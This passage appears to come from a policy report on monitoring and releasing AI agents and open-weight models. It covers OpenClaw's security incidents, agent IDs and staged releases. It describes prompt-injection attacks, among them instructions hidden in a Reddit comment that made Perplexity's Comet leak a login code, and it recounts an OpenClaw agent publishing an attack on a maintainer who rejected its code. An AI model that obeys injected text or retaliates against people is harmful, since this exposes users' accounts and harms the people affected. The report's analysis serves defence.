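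Tse and colleagues say a provider has a narrow view of how people use its model, even when a customer uses only that one closed model. The provider may know that an agent sent 300 invoices without knowing whether the firms owed the money. Providers' monitoring systems can also have gaps, such as those METR reported in October 2026 in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its agents inside the company.

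### Hosting companies and model hubs

A self-hosted agent still needs a copy of the weights, a computer to run on and outside services to work with. The companies that supply these could each do some of the monitoring that a vendor would otherwise do.

A third-party host that serves the model can best monitor an agent, because it can run most of the checks a closed vendor can. A cloud company that only rents out machines normally knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but doesn't read what the model writes. It could learn more by inspecting its customers' machines, but many firms run their own models to keep their data from outsiders.

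Chan and colleagues think the most promising approach is to look for very large deployments. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which is usually cheaper to rent than to buy, so a cloud company might notice them. The largest open-weight models are also hard to run without a data centre, so this check could cover some of the most capable agents.

It would be much less useful against the fraudster, because writing 300 invoices takes little computing power. A small model on a good home computer could probably do it. Someone with a larger operation could split it among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw anything unusual, or buy their own machines. Checks by cloud companies would therefore mainly catch large operations whose owners are careless or can't afford to hide them.

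Model hubs have less information about how models are used. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The hub can count those downloads and require an account for some models, but it cannot see what anyone does with a model afterwards, and an uncooperative user can get a copy elsewhere.

### Signed requests and agent identifiers

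Websites could track agents more easily if agents identified themselves. Browsers and other programs already send a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Anyone can copy this line, so some vendors also publish the ranges of internet addresses their agents use, which lets a website check whether a request came from the vendor's network.

A signed request provides stronger proof of where it came from. The vendor adds a digital signature that only its secret key can produce, and the website checks it against the vendor's published public key. But a fraudster's agent on the vendor's servers would have a valid signature too.

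A website can't trace a problem to a particular agent from the vendor's name alone. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of a system, roughly one user's session, have its own ID. The ID would include a unique code and could link to test results, past incidents, and any agents that created the instance or were created by it. If a shopping agent malfunctioned and began flooding websites with requests, the sites could block its ID and report it to the company running the agent, which could then shut down that instance instead of banning the whole product.

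Such an ID has to withstand three kinds of attack. Someone might alter it on the way to the website, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against invented IDs. To prevent a genuine ID from being reused, the company has to tie it to the particular messages the agent sends. If IDs were widespread but easy to forge or misuse, criminals could frame innocent people, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues advise investigators never to rely on an ID alone.

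A user who doesn't want to cooperate can leave the ID out. Websites and banks would then have to treat agents without one differently, for example by limiting how many requests they can make or refusing to let them move large sums. This would give users a reason to include the ID when their agents use channels built for software, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser could still pretend to be a person. Websites could use tests to tell agents from people, but software has become better at passing them, and stricter tests inconvenience people. A criminal could also borrow someone else's ID, or have that person's agent buy what the criminal needs.

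Honest people who run their own agents have no vendor to issue IDs for those agents. If services began to require IDs, these users might lose access or have to go back to a vendor. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated issuer but leave the practical details for later work. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not that the applicant is honest. A similar issuer of agent IDs would make agents easier to recognise again but wouldn't show that they were safe.

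*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves other basic questions open, including when an ID should reveal the user and whether there should be a central registry. It also considers separate channels for agents' traffic, which could help services enforce the use of IDs. It warns that attackers might use IDs to pick out particular agents and their users. Businesses could also use IDs to track a person's agent from site to site, much as they use cookies to track a browser. Partly for such reasons, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited trials, in areas such as payments and contact with people, and would still let agents without an ID use services.

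Few developers had adopted even the simpler measures by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents in their index published stable user-agent strings and address ranges. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents used user-agent strings like a browser's and home or local internet addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no evidence that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI.

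Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, since websites can easily block agents that identify themselves. Browser Use, one of the agents with a public harness, advertised that it could get past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's closed browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user acts just as a human assistant would. That is a reasonable argument for letting the agent read the page, but a weaker one for letting it hide that it is an agent.

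Marks on the output itself, such as hidden watermarks in images, have a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues point out that a company serving a closed model can add them to everything the model produces, but someone running an open-weight model can leave them out or remove them.

### Records kept by outside services

An agent that affects other people nearly always leaves a record with some company or victim, whatever model it uses. If a fraudster uses an agent to send 300 similar emails with attachments, for example, the mail provider can see them, and the bank that receives the money can see payments from firms that have never paid this customer before. Both can notice these patterns without knowing that an agent was involved, and the fraudster can't switch off their logs.

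This makes outside services the hardest of these monitors to avoid, but each one sees only part of what happened. The mail provider doesn't know whether anyone paid, and the bank doesn't know what the invoices looked like. Chan and colleagues note that a service's logs are good evidence of what an agent did with that service, while the logs of whoever runs the agent better show its overall behaviour. An uncooperative user will not keep such logs, or will delete them.

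The fraudster can also spread the work across several mail providers and use stolen accounts. Investigators would then have to combine records from different companies, which takes time and may require a warrant. A shared agent ID would make this easier, but the fraudster's agent probably wouldn't have one. Espionage is even harder to detect this way, because the most useful records are on the victim's own network, and a victim that isn't monitoring it won't notice the intrusion.

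The invoice firm is in a much better position, because it wants to know what its agent does. It can have the harness log every payment request and store a copy where the agent can't alter it. It can also ask its bank to hold the first payment to any new account number until an employee has phoned the supplier. That hold would have stopped the €1,800 payment under any of the four deployment forms.

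## Configuration and add-ons when users run an open agent

Firms and individuals who run their own agents have to arrange checks like these themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows what happens when many people run their own agents at once. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. In the last week of January 2026 he renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw, just as it became one of the most talked-about programs on the internet.

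### How OpenClaw works

Users talk to OpenClaw through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the connector for each chat app checks that the sender is on the user's list of permitted people, then passes the message to a central program called the gateway. OpenClaw then adds the earlier conversation and any stored instructions, and sends everything to the model the user has chosen. This can be a closed model such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight model on the user's own computer.

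If the model outputs a command to run, the gateway passes it to another process on the user's machine. This process compares the command with a list of allowed ones, checks whether it needs approval, and runs it. Without a sandbox, the command has full access to the machine's files and programs.

Users extend OpenClaw with skills. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. People share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill and that the agent can add skills to itself. OpenClaw gives an installed skill's instructions the same level of trust as instructions from the person who runs the agent.

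If the invoice firm used OpenClaw, it would have to decide who may message the agent, which commands need approval, whether to use a sandbox and which skills to trust. A vendor would normally make most of these decisions for the firm.

### Agents left open to the internet

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, investigated four early cases. In the first, on 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for users' connected apps and give the agents orders through the chat window.

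OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that the project's instructions recommend an encrypted tunnel for remote access. But users can change the setting, and the configuration file for Docker, a common way to install server software, opened OpenClaw to the network by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a code review that mostly defends the project, confirms this. It adds that since 26 January the software has refused to start without a password or token when it is open to the network.

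Published counts of exposed agents differ mainly because researchers counted on different dates and with different methods. Censys searched for the control page's title. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted the agents that the security company Bitsight saw over nearly two weeks. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported a much higher count from the same company. A blogger searched Censys's data again at the end of March for CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

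| Date in 2026 | Exposed agents | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Title of the control page |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz | All agents seen in the period |
| Reported 9 February | 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses | SecurityScorecard | Page icons, security certificates and domain names |
| Reported 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, through Constantinescu | Live dashboard |
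| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Censys's software label, on four ports |

The figures of 21,000 and 135,000 are compatible. The counts were made almost two weeks apart, at a time of very fast growth, and Censys searched only for pages with the two older names, so it missed agents already showing the name OpenClaw. It isn't possible to tell how much of the sixfold difference came from growth and how much from method.

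CyberDesserts infers that exposure then fell by about 53%. Some of the fall is probably real, since people had read the warnings, but the March search covered only four ports. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed agents in late March, about eight times the Censys figure from the same period. CyberDesserts gives its exact search and the time of the scan, so its lower figure is easier to check.

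These counts cover all agents that a stranger could reach, but a stranger could take over only some of them. Censys found that most of the agents it saw still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of the 40,214 agents it counted, or 32%, as vulnerable to an attacker running commands on the machine.

### Malicious skills

On 26 January, a researcher showed how easily a harmful skill could spread. According to MITRE, the researcher hid a malicious instruction in a skill and exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

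Criminals were soon doing the same. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that the monitoring group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected users' computers. The security company Koi later reported 341 malicious skills, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). Clawspiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026), a weaker source, gives the registry's size as 2,857 skills, which would make about 12% of them malicious.

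*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports 335 malicious skills on a registry of more than 5,700. These are probably the largest campaign within Koi's 341 rather than a separate discovery, and the registry had roughly doubled since Koi's count. The often-repeated figure of 1,184 was published later in February by the Chinese security company Antiy, and apparently includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's figure is better for estimating the share of the registry that was malicious in early February, and Antiy's for estimating how many malicious skills had ever been uploaded.

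Several academic studies give much higher figures, because they count warnings from automatic scanners:

- *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) examined 26,502 skills and found that the platform's own signals labelled more than 30% suspicious or malicious.
- Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report*, found that 46% of 21,420 skills had at some point received a risk warning from at least one service.
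- Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that at least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 skills in June, or 39%.

Very few of these warnings identify malware. In Xiong and Zhang's data, ClawHub's AI scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. A skill that manages someone's email has to handle a password and contact a server, so a scanner may label it suspicious even if its author is honest.

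### A flaw that needed one click

Some users who configured OpenClaw carefully and installed no bad skills were still vulnerable because of mistakes in its code. The security company depthfirst described the best-known mistake, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, on 1 February in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).

The control page accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent the user's secret token. An attacker could therefore make a link containing the address of their own server and collect the token from anyone who clicked it. With the token, the attacker could connect to the victim's real gateway, turn off confirmation requests, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer.

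According to GitLab's vulnerability database, the attack also worked on OpenClaw agents that accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser makes the outgoing connection.

In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" but knew only of demonstration attacks. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* also found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

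Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. More than half concerned the gateway or the connections to chat apps. Some chat connections identified permitted senders by a name the sender could change. The filter for dangerous commands checked a command's text, so an attacker could evade it by writing the same command another way.

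Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads. This doesn't mean that prompt injection was rare, because an advisory usually describes a mistake that a programmer can correct, and nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction. In MITRE's fourth case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that tricked the model into running a script. The script added instructions to the agent's later prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders.

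### Fixing the software and getting people to install the fix

OpenClaw's developers fixed the one-click flaw before it became public. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fixed version to 30 January, two days before depthfirst's article. Chen and colleagues compared the timing of three public reports with security work on GitHub. In two cases the work followed the report within a day, and in the third it preceded the report by more than nine days. Three cases are too few to establish a typical response time, but they don't suggest neglect.

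The developers could not install the fix on users' machines themselves. Of the exposed agents that SecurityScorecard found in early February, 78% still displayed one of the project's two earlier names, and so probably predated the fix. The owners of these exposed agents may be less careful than most users, since they had left their agents open to the internet. Nobody knows how many other users updated, because a scan can't detect an agent behind a home router.

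#### Scanning the registry

ClawHub now shows results from three scanners for nearly every skill. One uses a language model, another searches the files for known patterns, and the third is VirusTotal. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), the results page for one skill, says the registry's reviewer, ClawScan, reads a skill's files but doesn't run them.

Xiong and Zhang tested how well the scanners work by having two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person ought to examine, whether or not it seemed malicious.

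| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged skills that it caught | Share of its own flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Even among the skills that all three scanners passed, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The researchers drew their sample from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may differ for the whole registry. The rates are still too poor for a user to treat a clean result as proof of safety.

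Feedback from other users is not much of a check either. The registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and 78% of the June skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills the researchers could read, 58% contained signs of running commands on the user's machine, which would give them a good deal of power over it.

Checking skills when people first publish them would catch most of the known problem skills. In Chen and colleagues' data, 9,040 of the 9,075 skills that ever received a warning already had one on their first version. The other 35 first received a warning on a later version, half of them within about an hour. This analysis relies on scanner warnings, so it does not cover problem skills that scanners miss.

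#### The audit, the new version and the foundation

In September, the OpenClaw project announced the results of an OpenAI-supported audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two serious and none critical, and fixes for all that needed one. A common fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. Suwansathit and colleagues had found a similar problem in April. Each part of OpenClaw handled trust decisions separately, so a patch to one part often left the same weakness in another.

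OpenClaw's default settings have improved less than its code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) summarises The Register's criticism of the version released in August. That version adds a sandbox for untrusted code, but users have to turn it on, and OpenClaw stores passwords and keys unencrypted. The installer also postpones the more complicated settings so that people can start sooner, which probably means that more of them will never look at those settings.

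A US non-profit foundation now looks after OpenClaw. OpenAI is a major donor, and Tencent and Red Hat pay people to work on the software. The foundation promises to keep OpenClaw neutral between AI companies and under the permissive MIT licence. Steinberger joined OpenAI in early 2026 but "keeps making the calls", according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation. An employee of one model developer therefore has the final say on technical decisions about software that also connects to its competitors' models. The licence limits the harm this could do, because anyone unhappy with the project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately.

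### The same attacks on closed agents

Closed agents have some of the same problems. Staufer and colleagues' index lists security incidents or reported concerns for eight of its 30 agents, including Comet, Perplexity's closed browser agent.

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a Reddit reply. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account. The attack required no misconfiguration or malicious add-on, because Comet was logged in to the user's accounts and the model couldn't distinguish the user's request from a stranger's text.

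*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three capabilities that make this attack possible: the agent can see private data, read text from strangers, and send information out. Comet and OpenClaw have all three, and so does the invoice agent, whether or not its code is public.

A vendor's servers can have ordinary security flaws too. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026. They combined a flaw in the image software behind OpenAI's public forum with a mistake in the company's login system. They then used an employee's Codex agent to access OpenAI's private code and propose a harmless change as proof. The researchers work for a company that sells security testing, but OpenAI could easily check their demonstration.

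Closed and open agents can also share code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes that companies often model their private agents on open projects like OpenClaw, or build directly on the open code. Microsoft's Scout, a business agent, uses OpenClaw technology. A flaw found in the public code may therefore also exist in private products that outsiders can't inspect.

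### How much of the harm came from openness

OpenClaw is open source, runs on users' own machines, has very broad access and accepts add-ons from almost anyone. These are separate design choices, and only the first concerns the licence. The table covers what would have changed if Steinberger had kept the code private but changed nothing else.

| Failure | Main cause | Effect of keeping the code private |
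|---|---|---|
| Control pages on the internet | Users ran their own servers, some with an unsafe Docker default | Little; people misconfigure closed server software too |
| Malicious skills | Open uploads, weak checks and full trust in installed skills | Little; a private program can have an open registry |
| One-click flaw | A programming mistake | Harder for both depthfirst and criminals to find |
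| Slow updates | No automatic repair of users' copies | Little by itself; a closed program can update itself, but so can an open one |
| Prompt injection | A model that can't reliably separate orders from other text, combined with broad access | None, as Comet shows |

Most of the harm therefore came from broad privileges, weak defaults and users running the software themselves. Hosting the agent on a vendor's servers would have prevented the exposed control pages and the slow updates, but many people chose OpenClaw to keep their messages and files away from vendors.

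Openness made some of this harder to control. Anyone can publish a version of OpenClaw with the safety checks removed, and the foundation can't force a setting on people who don't want it. But the public code also let depthfirst and others look for flaws without an invitation. The high number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw was less secure than a private agent with no published advisories.

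A developer could fix many of these problems without making the agent proprietary. It could turn the sandbox on by default, give each skill only the access it needs and install security updates automatically. Security researcher O'Reilly told 404 Media that there will always be a trade-off between what an agent can do and how risky it is, and advised users not to grant access merely for convenience. The invoice firm could let OpenClaw read invoices and prepare payments while an employee approves them in the bank's app. The agent would save less time, but a hostile email couldn't make it send money.

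### Scott Shambaugh and the missing owner

When a self-run agent harms a stranger, that person may not know who runs it. This happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the software, and Shambaugh rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then published an article that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI.

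Shambaugh could see the agent's GitHub account and website, but neither identified an owner. About a week later, someone contacted him anonymously and admitted to running the agent. They described it as an experiment and said that the agent had its own accounts and used models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did.

The owner came forward without having been found, and stayed anonymous. The public had only the owner's word for how much of the article was the agent's idea, which could matter a great deal to a court deciding who was responsible. An agent identifier might have helped, but an owner who wanted to stay hidden could have left it out.

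Companies probably held better evidence than Shambaugh did. GitHub would normally have an email address and connection records for the account. If a closed model wrote the article, its vendor could have searched any logs it kept for sentences from the text. Shambaugh would have needed the vendor's help or a court order for that search.

If OpenClaw runs on a closed model, the model's vendor can also suspend the owner's account. But OpenClaw can switch to another model when a request fails, so an owner who has set up a backup model may hardly notice.

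## Release and withdrawal: decisions that can and cannot be undone

A vendor can suspend one OpenClaw owner's account or withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic did the latter in June 2026, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, so before release it has to settle many questions that a closed developer can revisit later.

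### From capability tests to a release

A developer usually starts by testing a model's abilities in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. The developer compares the results with a threshold, a level of ability above which it thinks the model could help someone do serious harm. If the model is above the threshold, the developer considers whether safeguards would reduce the risk enough. The developer then decides whether to keep the model private, give a few parties access, sell a public service or publish the weights.

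Anthropic's Mythos models went through these steps in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wrote in June that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", partly because they could give attackers help that a search engine couldn't.

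In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in use. To help catch them, it began storing all traffic to these models for 30 days. Its decision to release Fable 5 therefore depended on being able to monitor customers and improve the safeguards afterwards.

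None of this would have worked with public weights, because people can run them without the classifiers or the stored traffic. Anyone with the hardware would have had the equivalent of Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working attacks.

A closed developer can assess the product as customers will use it, including its filters, while an open developer has to assess what a skilled attacker could do by modifying the weights. The same model may therefore be safe enough to sell as a closed product but too dangerous to release with open weights. It remains safe enough to sell only as long as the closed developer's safeguards work and nobody steals the weights.

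Some technical options also fall between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe running part of a model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This is slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Researchers don't yet understand well how the difficulty of reconstruction depends on the model's size or the share that stays hidden. Another idea is to publish a model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

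A simpler step is to offer fine-tuning as a service first. A developer that intends to publish the weights might even leave that service unrestricted for a while, to see how people try to modify the model while there is still time to change plans.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, adapts this kind of decision to open-weight models. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the best available. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, which develops such models and would have to follow the recommendations.

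The starting point was an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Many of its procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, watch how people use a model or take a release back. The new framework keeps the same six stages and changes the steps that rely on this assumption:

1. Risk identification: list the ways in which open release makes misuse and accidents more likely or more serious.
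2. Risk thresholds: set red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings.
3. Risk analysis: test the model, including after deliberate tampering, and compare it with what existing tools already allow.
4. Risk evaluation: place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: concentrate on measures that act before release or stay in the weights.
6. Risk governance: divide responsibility among the developer and the people who adapt, host and deploy the model.

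In the second stage, the developer considers four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, which for public weights could be a hospital, a bank or somebody's home. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and public weights are available to all four at once.

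Enabling capability is what the model could do at worst, after skilled fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better software security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace the fourth. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, once defenders have caught up. Open weights can help defenders catch up faster, because they can use the model too.

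Tse and colleagues give no scale or formula for combining the four dimensions. They recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones but don't say how much lower, and they accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Resilience is the most awkward dimension to apply because they refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every country can download the weights on the same day. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country, and few developers know much about that country's hospitals or power stations.

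The fourth stage turns these judgements into release rules:

| Zone | Risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation, and follow what happens |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer a service while considering the weights |
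| Red | Crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can only hope that hosts, defenders and others respond.

The yellow zone is difficult because some of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable, such as vetting its users, stop working once the weights are released. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release makes sense only if something has changed in the meantime. Tests might have shown that the model is less dangerous than its developer feared, or defenders might have fixed the software it could attack. The framework tells developers to keep reducing the risk until it is acceptable, but it doesn't specify what evidence would move a model from yellow to green.

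How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. One that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs much less. This saves effort, but small increases in what each release allows could add up to a large one over a series of releases. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

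### Leaving out loss of control

The first stage leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against people's intentions and that people can't stop. Tse and colleagues exclude it because they say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

An agent can escape its limits even when its model's weights aren't public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's closed models. Public weights also let more researchers study why models misbehave.

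The reason is less convincing in a framework based on the fact that nobody can take back released weights. OpenAI said it had deactivated the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but the developer of a published model that behaved the same way could do nothing about existing copies. Tse and colleagues themselves also describe methods for monitoring open-weight models after release as underdeveloped, so evidence is lacking partly because nobody is in a position to look for it.

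The omission also fits badly with the rest of the framework. Its red lines, taken from the earlier framework, include some for loss of control. Under its governance section, developers should disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model could form a harmful intent while its answers look compliant. A developer following the framework would have to hold back a model that crossed a loss-of-control line, but the framework doesn't explain how publication changes that risk. Listing the risk as uncertain would have been better. A shorter list suits Z.ai commercially, but that doesn't show that the motive was commercial.

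### Three staged releases

Until recently, open-weight developers seldom reported releasing models in stages. Casper and colleagues examined ten popular model families from 2025 and found no mention of staged release as a safety measure for any of them. The table compares three releases from 2026, one closed and two open.

| Model | First users | Delay | Use of the delay | Could it have changed the decision? |
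|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | About two months until Fable 5 | Fixing software; building classifiers | Yes, and it changed what the public got |
| GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | About two weeks until public weights | Testing and strengthening controls | In principle, but Z.ai announced the length in advance |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, through Moonshot's apps and API | 12 days until public weights | No stated safety purpose | In principle, but Moonshot had promised a date |

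#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls the restriction unusual. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got access first so that they could strengthen their code and share what they learned. 9to5Mac (2026) reported on 2 June that an expansion would bring the programme to around 200 organisations.

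Anthropic also used these two months to build the classifiers for Fable 5. It controlled the weights throughout, so it could have extended the delay, narrowed access or abandoned the model. The drawback was that Anthropic decided who counted as a defender. A small software company outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own code, even though attackers might soon have something similar.

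Access to the less protected versions stayed restricted after the general release of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only a small set of vetted organisations had access to the later Mythos 5.1.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and would give selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai also said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, and offered to scan open-source projects.

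The partners' head start was probably short. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews reposted on 18 August, describes a limited release to trusted partners. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for subscriptions and API access at a time when the weights were not yet available. Tse and colleagues say API access followed the partners' evaluation, which would fit both accounts if the partners had only a few days. While the full model's weights were still unreleased, Z.ai published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

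Z.ai could still have postponed the release or kept the weights private. But it announced the two-week period before its partners had finished testing, and none of these accounts mentions a result that would have stopped publication. Two weeks is long enough to find many flaws, but probably too short for the people who run the affected software to install fixes.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice and say Z.ai published the full weights "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". Their source is Z.ai's own post of 14 August, at the start of the two weeks, so it is evidence of what Z.ai planned but not of what the evaluations found.

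#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Maier notes that the model was available in Moonshot's apps and API at once, and that Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had already removed hacking material from the model's training before the release, so it didn't need those 12 days for that. The weights came out on schedule, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

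The AI Security Institute did not publish its finding that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks until December, a month after the model's release. In October, that result could have given Moonshot a reason to delay the release. By December, defenders could only use it to learn what capabilities attackers might already have.

Outsiders had been faster with the previous model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test that the two government bodies ran between those dates. Moonshot then released the weights as promised, but under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

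This doesn't show that Moonshot would have ignored a bad result. In the test, K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, but it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks. Even a delay with no stated safety purpose can be useful if outsiders finish testing before it ends and the developer is willing to act on what they find.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official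 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when the model became unavailable. A script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a short greeting got its last reply just before 9:58 pm. The next request, at 9:59 pm, failed with a message to use Opus 4.8 instead. This was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

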